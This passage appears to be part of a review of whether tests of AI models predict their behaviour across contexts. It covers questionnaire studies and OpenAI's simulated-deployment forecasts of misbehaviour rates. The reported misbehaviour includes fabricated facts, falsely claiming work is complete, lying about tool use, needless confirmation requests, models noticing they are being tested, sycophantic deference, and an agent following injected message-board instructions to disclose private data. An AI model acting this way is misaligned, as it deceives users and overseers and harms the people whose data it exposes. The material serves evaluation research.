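Statisticians separate the two possibilities by splitting scores into parts. Suppose two models play a game under two framings, with these invented rates of cooperation:

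| | Rival | Old partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Average | 55 | 65 | 60 |

The overall average is 60. Playing against a rival lowers cooperation by 5 points on average, and Model A is 10 points below the overall average. From these two effects alone, Model A's rate against a rival would be 60 − 5 − 10 = 45. The actual rate is 30, and the 15-point difference is the interaction of model and context. Over the four cells, the variance is 25 for framing, 100 for model and 225 for interaction, so interaction makes up 64 percent of the total. The interaction was zero in the previous section's example, where all three models responded to the framings identically.

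Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, made this calculation on a very large scale, with words in place of framings. They asked 10 open-weight models to rate words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, funny or masculine a word is. The vocabulary ran to more than 100,000 words, and each model rated each word five times per scale, which gave 74.9 million ratings. Their equation for a single rating is:

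y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

Here μ is the overall average rating, τ is how far a word's average rating across models departs from μ, and β is a model's tendency to rate every word high or low. The interaction, ι, is the additional effect specific to one model and one word, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. Statisticians call this a crossed random-effects model. It is "crossed" because every model rates every word, and the effects are "random" because the calculation treats the words and models as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each kind of effect varies.

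On average across the 14 scales, shared views of the words accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance and the interaction for 16.9 percent. General tendencies and variation between runs made up the rest. The interaction was smallest for how positive a word is, at 4.8 percent, and largest for its association with men or women, at 34.0 percent. To check whether chance could explain the interaction, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings without one. The same analysis attributed less than 0.04 percent of the variance in those ratings to the interaction.

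Kriegmair and Wulff also found that a model's peculiarities on one scale were related to its peculiarities on the others. They predicted each model's interaction terms on one scale from its terms on the other 13. These explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as another model's terms did, depending on the model.

If we set aside general tendencies and run-to-run noise, about a third of the remaining variation between words (16.9 out of 49) was specific to individual models. If the share were similar for deployment contexts, a company could learn roughly two thirds of its agent's pattern across contexts from tests of other models.

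Some of that third may still reflect how a model uses the scale, which Kriegmair and Wulff wanted to exclude. The term β can only raise or lower all of a model's ratings by the same amount. A model might agree with the others about which words are funnier but avoid the ends of the scale. It would then rate funny words lower and dull words higher than the others do, and the equation would include those differences in the interaction. The same habit on several scales could also help explain why a model's peculiarities were related across them.

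There are more basic reasons not to apply the figure to deployment. The models rated single words, with no user, history, tools or consequences, and rating a word is not a decision. Each scale also had only one standard prompt, so the analysis cannot separate a model's response to a word from its response to the wording of the task. For example, the emotional arousal scale ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. A model that reversed the scale would appear to rate words very differently from other models, and arousal had the second-largest interaction, at 22.6 percent.

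The shares also depend on the range of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 includes words that almost any model would rate very differently from one another, which increases the part that models share. A purchasing agent's contexts may all be fairly similar orders for office supplies, so the shared part could be smaller and the model's own peculiarities relatively more important. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences between models persist when a word appears in context, and whether they predict anything about the models' behaviour.

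## Do test scores track behaviour across contexts within one model?

Kocielnik and colleagues collected a test score and a sample of behaviour from each of 11 models in every context. Because they calculated a separate correlation for each model, theirs is probably the closest published study to the purchasing example, although it used a questionnaire rather than a game and laboratory tasks rather than real work.

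### Stated intentions and personality traits

Even in people, broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior (1991) relies on narrower questions that name the exact action and situation. According to the theory, people act on their intentions. An intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, whether other people seem to expect it (the subjective norm), and whether the person feels able to do it (perceived behavioural control). In people, intentions measured this way correlate with later behaviour at about .47.

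Kocielnik and colleagues wrote 13 statements of this kind for each of four tasks. Each statement, such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", was about a policy the model might follow, and the model rated its agreement from 1 to 7. Each task had two policies, which the model rated separately.

| Task | What the model does | The two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decides in each of 20 rounds how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a few cards wipe out the round's gains | Avoid losses; seek gains |
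| Sycophancy | Answers 52 moral dilemmas, then answers again after the user suggests the opposite | Judge independently; defer when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answers 30 factual questions and rates its confidence twice | Match confidence to accuracy; keep confidence stable |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Categorise without bias; categorise quickly and intuitively |

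For comparison, the researchers also used the Big Five Inventory. Its 44 statements, such as "is talkative", mention no task or policy.

Combining three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds gave 27 contexts. With two policies, each model had 54 data points per task. Each point paired the model's rating of a policy with a score for how closely its behaviour matched that policy. In one arm, the model answered the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did the two in separate conversations, and the task prompt mentioned no policy.

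### One conversation or two

The table gives the average within-model correlation for each task, using the part of the questionnaire that predicted best in a shared conversation.

| Task | Part of the questionnaire | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

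In a shared conversation, the overall average was .40 without the implicit-bias task, which is within the usual range for people, and .25 with it. Kocielnik and colleagues had reason to leave that task out, since it targets automatic associations that people cannot easily control.

Neither average describes individual models well. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a coefficient of .75 over all its tasks and Qwen3-235B had .72, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −.53, which means its behaviour tended to match a policy less when it endorsed that policy more strongly.

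Separating the conversations removed the relationship for most of the 11 models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66, up from .38) still had clearly positive coefficients. Qwen3-235B fell from .72 to −.14. A company that had tested Qwen3-235B only in shared conversations would have been very confident in a questionnaire that did not predict the model's behaviour in separate conversations.

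Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even when the test and the task were in the same conversation. For the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks, the most predictive trait had an average correlation with behaviour of only .06 or .07. Three of the 88 correlations for individual models were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and two of the three had the wrong sign.

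Kocielnik and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers need questionnaires about specific behaviour. They may be right, but the comparison favoured the planned-behaviour questionnaire, which came in two versions per task, so its scores could vary with the version. The Big Five statements stayed the same, and only the system prompt, temperature and seed changed. When a model answered them again under the same settings in a new conversation, its two sets of scores correlated at .01 to .10, depending on the trait. Most of the variation in Big Five scores within a model was therefore noise, which no behaviour could have tracked. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry but argue that naming the behaviour is what makes the narrower questionnaire better.

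### When the questionnaire changes the behaviour

A model's answers to a questionnaire become part of the input for whatever it does next in the same conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues measured the effect by comparing behaviour after each questionnaire with behaviour in a fresh conversation.

| Earlier in the conversation | Gave in to the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 8.9 |
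| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |
| Questionnaire about judging independently or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questionnaire about deferring or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |

After rating statements about independent judgement, the models almost never gave in to the user, although nobody had told them to act on their answers. They also gave in slightly less often after the questionnaire about deferring than after no questionnaire. The Big Five questionnaire changed their behaviour in moral dilemmas and card games, though it is unrelated to either. Only implicit bias stayed much the same regardless of what came before it.

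The effect was extreme in some models. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to the user after the questionnaire, but gave in most of the time without it. These models would have passed as independent-minded in a safety test that left the questionnaire in the conversation.

As a remedy, Kocielnik and colleagues recommend running the test and the task in separate conversations, as with the game and the purchasing work. The one exception is for agents that write down a plan before they act, when the plan then remains in their input. For these agents, it is realistic to test how well behaviour follows a statement in the same conversation, provided the statement resembles the plans the agent actually writes.

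### Fifty-four data points, six contexts

The study covered fewer contexts than its number of data points suggests. Changing the seed or the temperature does not change what the prompt means, which leaves six combinations of three system prompts and two policies. The system prompts were also nearly interchangeable. One was empty, one read "You are a helpful assistant." and one read "Respond to instructions."

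Most of the variation came from the difference between the two policies. When Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted each model's averages and plotted the data for a shared conversation, the points for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias formed two separate clusters, one for each policy. A correlation across two tight clusters is barely more informative than one across two points. The published 95 percent confidence interval for honesty, .63 to .72, is far too narrow because it treats each model's 54 data points as independent.

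The scoring creates a further problem in separate conversations. Since the task prompt mentioned no policy, the scoring apparently counted each sample of behaviour twice, once for how well it matched each policy. In an invented example, two models fill in the questionnaire identically, but one gives in to the user in 20 percent of dilemmas in every context and the other in 80 percent.

| Policy | Rating by both models | Match for the model that gives in 20% of the time | Match for the model that gives in 80% of the time |
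|---|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 6 | 80% | 20% |
| Defer when uncertain | 3 | 20% | 80% |

The correlation is 1 for one model and −1 for the other, although neither model's behaviour varies. The coefficient reflects whether a model gives the higher rating to the policy that its usual behaviour resembles. This is useful information about the model's level, but not about its pattern across contexts.

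This could also explain the strange result for implicit bias. The models' word associations were about equally stereotyped in every context, while their ratings depended heavily on the policy. If a model endorses unbiased categorisation more than quick, intuitive categorisation, but always makes stereotyped associations, the scoring produces a strong negative correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues instead compare the result with compensatory effort, in which people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, but that explanation is not needed to account for the data.

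A check on the shared conversations avoids part of the problem. For each setting, the researchers calculated how much the model's stated intention differed between the two policies and how much its raw behaviour differed, then correlated these differences across all 297 pairs from the 11 models. The correlation was .46 for the card game, −.02 for sycophancy and .16 for implicit bias. The strong negative relationship for implicit bias and the positive one for sycophancy therefore disappeared. The check does not work for honesty, because the two policies are not opposites.

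The card game result holds up best under this scrutiny. Its data points also rose gradually within each policy instead of falling into two clusters. But some of the .46 may come from differences between models in how strongly they react to wording, and the average within-model correlation was only .12 when the conversations were separate.

### Slopes within and between models

Kocielnik and colleagues also split the relationship into a part within models and a part between models, much like the earlier split of the covariance. The results are standardised slopes, so a slope of .50 means that behaviour rises by half a standard deviation when the questionnaire score rises by one standard deviation. For sycophancy and the card game, the table uses the parts of the questionnaire that the researchers chose in advance on theoretical grounds. These differ from the parts used in the earlier table.

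| Task and part of the questionnaire | Within, same conversation | Between, same conversation | Within, separate | Between, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, control | .21 | .19 | .03 | .00 |
| Sycophancy, norm | .17 | .38 | −.24 | .00 |
| Honesty, attitude | .47 | .14 | .44 | −.07 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −.63 | −.03 | −.70 | .00 |

For implicit bias, the slope is −.63 within models and −.03 between them. The scoring alone could produce the second figure, so the contrast is not a clear illustration of why the two levels need separate analysis. In the invented example above, one model's matches were 80 and 20 percent and the other's were 20 and 80, so both averaged 50. Whenever behaviour is constant and the policies are exact opposites, every model has the same average outcome, which leaves no differences between models to explain. The slopes of .00 in the last column fit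 this account, since they occur for exactly the three tasks with opposite policies. The −.03 is therefore poor evidence about whether models that profess less bias show less of it.

The Big Five results provide a cleaner contrast because the researchers compared those scores with raw behaviour. On the card game, models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as more neurotic people do, with a slope of .63 in the expected direction. Within models the slope was −.05. Neuroticism scores might therefore help someone choose a cautious model but not predict when that model will be cautious. However, this was one of eight combinations of trait and task, tested on 11 models. Another combination, openness and implicit bias, had a larger slope of .96 in the wrong direction.

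The main positive result in separate conversations is for honesty, with a correlation of .53, which Kocielnik and colleagues attribute to differences between models. They argue that the models that most favour calibrated confidence also adjust their confidence most reliably.

Differences in level between models cannot explain the average correlation of .53, because the researchers calculated each correlation within a single model. The slopes between models also show no sign of a gradient. The slope was .14 in a shared conversation, with an interval from −.40 to .67, and −.07 in separate ones, though 11 models may be too few to reveal a gradient.

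A robustness check in the same paper suggests a better explanation. Three models had correlations close to 1 (Claude Haiku 4.5 at .86, Qwen3-235B at .95 and Llama 3.3 70B at .97) and seven others had .15 or less, so the average of .53 describes hardly any of the models. Even the three high values may be weak evidence about contexts, since a model gets a correlation near 1 simply by giving the higher rating to whichever honesty policy it matched better.

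### Thirty personas

In another part of the study, Kocielnik and colleagues used much more varied contexts, replacing the three system prompts with 30 short character descriptions, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. They kept the temperature and seed fixed, so the 30 descriptions and two policies gave 60 data points per task.

The personas made the questionnaire answers more repeatable. For openness, the correlation between scores from two conversations under the same settings rose from .01 to .61. But behaviour in separate conversations did not become more predictable. The correlation moved from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy and from .53 to .38 for honesty, and it barely changed for the other two tasks. No model gained a clearly positive coefficient, and in the two models that already had one, it fell to .40 and .50.

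This gap between self-description and behaviour matters to companies that give their agents a character and then test it with a questionnaire. But the experiment is a weak test of personas in general, because being a discus thrower has little bearing on whether to defer to a user or turn over more cards. When Serapio-García and colleagues told models how extraverted or anxious to be, the instructions did affect the social media posts they wrote.

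Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, had already tried personas more obviously connected to the task. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect on how often the models gave in to a user. Telling them to be self-disciplined raised their self-regulation scores but did not reliably change their risk-taking. These results are harder to dismiss, although an agreeable person could still stick to a moral judgement.

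### Earlier comparisons of questionnaires and behaviour

The main experiment by Han and colleagues tested 12 models with Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires. It used much the same tasks as the later study, always in separate conversations and under 27 settings. For each model and task, they estimated how the questionnaire scores related to behaviour. About 24 percent of the relationships were statistically significant, but only 52 percent of those had the same direction as in people, and guessing would give 50 percent.

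Agreement with people matters only if a researcher reads the scores as a sign of a human-like personality. A consistent relationship in the opposite direction would be just as useful for prediction. Some of the relationships may be real, since 24 percent is well above the about 5 percent expected by chance. But a company could rely on them only if they also appeared in new contexts, which the study did not test.

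The largest Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, stood out because 82 percent of its relationships, significant or not, ran in the same direction as in humans. Kocielnik and colleagues note that it was also one of their most coherent models in a shared conversation. Its coefficient of −.14 in separate conversations casts doubt on whether this coherence is a stable property of the model.

Jung and colleagues found weak or negative correlations between test scores and behaviour across models, and their results suggest that questionnaires can pass a standard check without predicting behaviour. The models' sexism and racism scores correlated at .47, much as psychologists would expect from research on people, so a tester who only compared the questionnaires with one another would have judged them sound. Yet within model families, larger models tended to score lower on racism than smaller ones while steering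 Black users more strongly towards poorer neighbourhoods.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers safety training, whereas a request for a reference letter or a list of neighbourhoods does not. If so, the model can detect that bias is at issue in the test but not in the task, and a cooperation game might fail to predict behaviour for a similar reason.

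Their measure of sexist behaviour is also flawed. It compares how often words from five lists appear in letters about women and men. The list of caring, "communal" words contains "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his", letters about women score higher on this list through grammar alone. This raises the sexism scores of all models, and by different amounts if some use more pronouns than others. A low correlation between test scores and this measure can therefore come from flaws in either one.

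Self-descriptions can also misstate a model's level on a trait. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) turned questionnaire statements into everyday situations in which a user needs advice. Many of the 25 models they tested described themselves as not at all impulsive but tended to recommend the impulsive option. Each model was one data point, so this comparison doesn't test whether a model's self-descriptions track its behaviour across contexts.

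### From games to agent tasks

A game has an advantage over a questionnaire because the model has to make choices instead of describing itself. But no published study seems to have tested models on both a cooperation game and a realistic agent task, using the same framings, and correlated the results within each model. The coefficient the company needs for the purchasing agent is therefore unknown.

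*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews several of these experiments, describes models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma but uncooperative in coordination games, where players gain by making the same choice but disagree about which one. If behaviour differs this much between two simple games, a score from one of them may not predict how a model negotiates by email.

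The closest study is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which uses games from behavioural economics to predict how well teams of AI agents carry out scientific work. According to the paper, earlier research had mostly examined pairs of players or single games, and had never tested whether behaviour in games predicts performance in realistic collaboration.

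Team performance is a different criterion from keeping agreements, because a team can produce good research when one agent takes more than its share of the computing time, or bad research when all its agents are fair. A cooperative profile also describes a model as a whole, so it could help someone choose models for a team but would not show which suppliers a purchasing agent is likely to break its word to, or under what pressures.

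## Do test results predict how often a model misbehaves in deployment?

A developer that keeps records of how people use its models can compare a test with real use directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which OpenAI published in June 2026, makes such a comparison. In its test, a new model continues conversations that users had with an older one. In hiring, this would be called a work sample, because the test consists of the same kind of work as the job.

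### Replaying real conversations

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
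4. Another model, the grader, checks every reply for each known category of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for that category.
5. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and made forecasts for three models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before anyone looked at the outcomes.

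One advantage of real openings is that a model can hardly tell the simulation from ordinary use. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, labelled 5.4 percent of the real conversations and 5.1 percent of the simulated ones as tests. It recognised at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, including all 299 transcripts of a prisoner's dilemma. While playing, GPT-5.2 had hardly ever reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, so the copy's ability to recognise the game does not show that GPT-5.2 played differently because of the test. But a company that relies on such a game should assume that the model can recognise it.

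### What a correlation of .91 measures

Across 60 combinations of category and deployment, forecast and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale. An increase from 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 replies counts as much on that scale as an increase from 10 to 100, so the most common categories do not dominate the result.

The correlation here is calculated across categories of misbehaviour, each counted once for each of the three models. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that the simulation separates common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones, which is easy because their rates differ so much. In GPT-5.4's real replies, the grader flagged fabricated facts about 150 times as often as remarks about being tested. A range this wide raises a correlation, just as a wide range of contexts does.

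The table shows nine of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
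| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

For GPT-5.4, a forecast that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2 did about as well as the simulation. Calculated from the published rates for all 20 categories, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is .87 for this no-change forecast and .88 for the simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the simulation method's median error as a factor of 1.5, meaning that a true rate of 10 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The no-change forecast for GPT-5.4 also has a median error of about 1.5.

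Correlating the changes removes most of this advantage. The change that the simulation implied for each category (forecast divided by GPT-5.2's rate) correlates at .39 with the change that occurred, on a logarithmic scale. The simulation's worst miss was calculator hacking, where it implied a steep fall but the rate tripled. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Without this category the correlation would be .73, although dropping the worst miss afterwards makes the method look better than it is. Both changes also start from the same GPT-5.2 rates, so chance errors in those rates push the correlation up. For extremism, the GPT-5.2 rate is based on only one or two flagged replies.

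### Beating a forecast of no change

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than the no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases that the grader later found:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Here N is the number of real replies in the sample, K is the number the grader flagged, and p is the forecast rate. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test did not support the hypothesis (p-value = .66).

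That average depends on very few categories, because common misbehaviour counts for more in this score. The simulation did much worse than the other forecast on fabricated facts, and better by almost as much on lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two forecasts are equally good, and another launch could easily have favoured either one.

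Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, arguing correctly that developers most need to foresee large changes. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of these categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, sorting the categories by outcome biases the comparison. A no-change forecast must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second, which puts it at a disadvantage in the first group and the simulation at a disadvantage in the second.

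Before a release, the developer knows which categories the simulation predicts will move, but not which ones actually will. For GPT-5.4, the simulation implied that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them, and the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast in four. This record is weaker than 8 out of 11, though eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

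The simulation outperformed OpenAI's existing tests, which use "challenging prompts", real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover only nine categories of prohibited content. Over the three launches, the rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92 percent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent). Three of the prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where every model passed every test, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

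The difference between the two tests is plausible, because a new model can improve on a test made of conversations in which an old model failed and still do worse elsewhere. Failure rates on the challenging prompts also don't directly estimate rates in deployment. GPT-5.1 failed 29.4 percent of the challenging prompts about harassment, but the grader flagged harassment in only 0.07 percent of its real replies. To forecast a real rate from the prompts, Williams and colleagues had to fit a line through three earlier models for each category. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than the line's in 6 of the 9 categories.

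### Changed conversations and an unrealistic environment

A simulation can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the test environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after GPT-5.4's release by running another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to openings from its own deployment. With "rerun" for the rate in that simulation:

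forecast / actual = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / actual)

The forecast and the rerun use the same model in the same environment, so the ratio between them reflects only the change in conversations. The ratio between the rerun and the actual rate reflects the environment, because the model and the kind of conversation stay the same. For example, if the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the rerun gives 20 and the actual rate is 40 (invented figures), each source of error accounts for a factor of two. If the actual rate were 10, the forecast would be right only because the two errors cancelled.

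The largest misses, including calculator hacking, came mostly from differences between the test environment and deployment. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test software generated replies differently from the software ChatGPT's users had, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can copy an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

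Before a release, a developer can measure the environment's error only on the old model. In the GPT-5.6 Sol safety report, OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.5, with several errors too large to be due to chance. Such an error can hide a real change of the same size.

Comparing one simulation with another may remove part of the error, if the environment distorts both models' rates in the same way. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which predicts almost no change. Comparing the GPT-5.4 forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 would instead suggest a large improvement. Multiplying 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much nearer to its actual rate of 63.4. For sexual content, the same correction would have made the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the actual rate was 110. OpenAI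 based its predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol on this kind of comparison between simulations.

Neither ratio accounts for the grader's mistakes. The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so if it wrongly flags a certain kind of harmless reply, both rates will be too high and may still agree perfectly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a suspected case involving fabricated facts, in which removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms. It also describes the pipeline as "still experimental". OpenAI later changed the pipeline so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use, which leaves the GPT-5.4 study as the best test of the method.

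### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to have their conversations published. Five newer OpenAI models wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, and a grader checked the replies for 19 categories of misbehaviour.

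Across categories and models, the rates in WildChat correlated with those in real use at .65, with a slope of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, so a category ten times as common as another in WildChat would be about 16 times as common in real use. About 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to tell a very rare problem from a common one, but far too rough to show whether a new model is twice as bad as the last.

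Sheahan and Carroll also compared the models within each category. For example, they ranked the five models by how often each fabricated facts in WildChat, and again by how often it did so in real use. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was .57, which would almost never arise by chance (p = .00002). This result is more informative than the .65 because each correlation concerns only one category, so differences between common and rare categories of misbehaviour cannot contribute to it. With five models, the correlation for any single category is very imprecise, so the evidence comes from the average.

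Predictions were much worse for six categories related to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was complete. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, since 95 percent of all predictions were within a factor of 11. Still, one would expect worse predictions for these categories, because most WildChat conversations are short (about two thirds of the sample have two user messages or fewer) and contain little work with tools.

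The correlations in these two studies have different units, and so they answer different questions.

| One data point | Correlation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A category in one model's deployment | .91 with recent conversations, .65 with WildChat | Which kinds of misbehaviour will be common? |
| The change in a category from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | .39 | Which kinds will become more or less common? |
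| A model, within one category | .57 on average, with WildChat | Which model does this most often? |
| A kind of conversation, within one model | Not reported | Where will this model misbehave? |

A company choosing a model for its purchasing work needs the third row, and one deciding where to restrict its agent needs the last row. Approving a model depends on how often it misbehaves, which the forecasts estimate directly. For that decision, the typical error of a factor of 1.5 and the occasional errors of a factor of 10 or 20 matter more than the coefficient of .91.

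A researcher could fill in the last row from OpenAI's records by sorting the openings by kind, such as medical questions or requests for code, and comparing simulated with actual rates of misbehaviour across kinds for one model. This would be difficult because misbehaviour is rare. The study had about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If these were divided equally among 20 kinds, each kind would contain about 12 cases of calculator hacking and only one or two of extremism.

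### Long tasks and other agents

The forecasts for ChatGPT leave out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with file attachments. A purchasing agent would normally run through one of these channels. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happened once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke rare failures.

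Each simulation also stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But their grader judges only the final reply, so this result is weak evidence about misconduct that is visible only over a longer exchange. An agent might promise a supplier a delivery date in one message and break the promise three weeks later, though neither message looks wrong by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for very long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

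For agents that use tools, a single turn can involve hundreds of actions, and replaying them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested its realism on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge saw the real and simulated versions of each turn and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model also had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

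This realism may not last as models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which the grader flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed this awareness. This makes test awareness less likely to explain the whole difference, though a model can also notice a test without mentioning it.

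Conduct towards other agents needs separate tests, because the opening of an old conversation cannot show how the other participants would respond to the new model. OpenAI has begun to develop such tests. In one, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board whose posts urged it to do things like disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged in 27 percent and never followed them. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised this test to provoke misbehaviour, so the 52 percent figure does not predict how often Sol would follow such instructions in real use. To derive a forecast from it, OpenAI would need records of how often agents encounter such messages in real use and how they respond.

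## How should contexts be sampled, and how many does a study need?

A correlation across contexts applies outside the study only if the study's contexts are a fair sample of the wider population of contexts. A researcher must therefore define that population first. For a company's purchasing agent, it could be every deal the company expects to make next year, or only deals above a certain value. A developer that sells the model to thousands of companies would need a much broader population. The same model can have a different level and a different correlation in each population.

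### Sampling situations as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s that researchers sampled people carefully but hardly sampled situations at all. He proposed representative design, in which researchers sample situations from a person's ordinary surroundings, as pollsters sample voters. Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, quotes a 1943 paper in which "individuals are replaced by situations or tasks" and a correlation across situations describes how well one person copes with them. A within-model correlation is the same calculation with a model in place of the person.

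*Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) describes a trial of the method on one university student. An assistant repeatedly stopped her during her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Of the 174 situations, Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the object was at right angles to her line of sight. Estimated and true sizes correlated at about .99 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation comes from the wide range of sizes, because the largest object was about 100,000 times as long as the smallest. Brunswik points out that she could be wrong by a factor of three or four without much effect on the correlation.

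Earlier studies of first impressions used many judges but had them judge very few people. In one, 63 judges rated the intelligence of 12 children from photographs. In the most extreme case, a crowd had to tell which of two people on a stage was a railroad president and which was a criminal. A larger crowd would not have made that experiment more informative about presidents and criminals in general. Studies of AI models have the same flaw when they collect thousands of runs from a handful of prompts.

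The two sample sizes lead to separate margins of error. In one of Brunswik's experiments, 25 judges rated photographs of 46 people, and the ratings of two traits correlated at about .6. The standard error of that correlation was .04 for generalising to new judges and .09 for new photographs.

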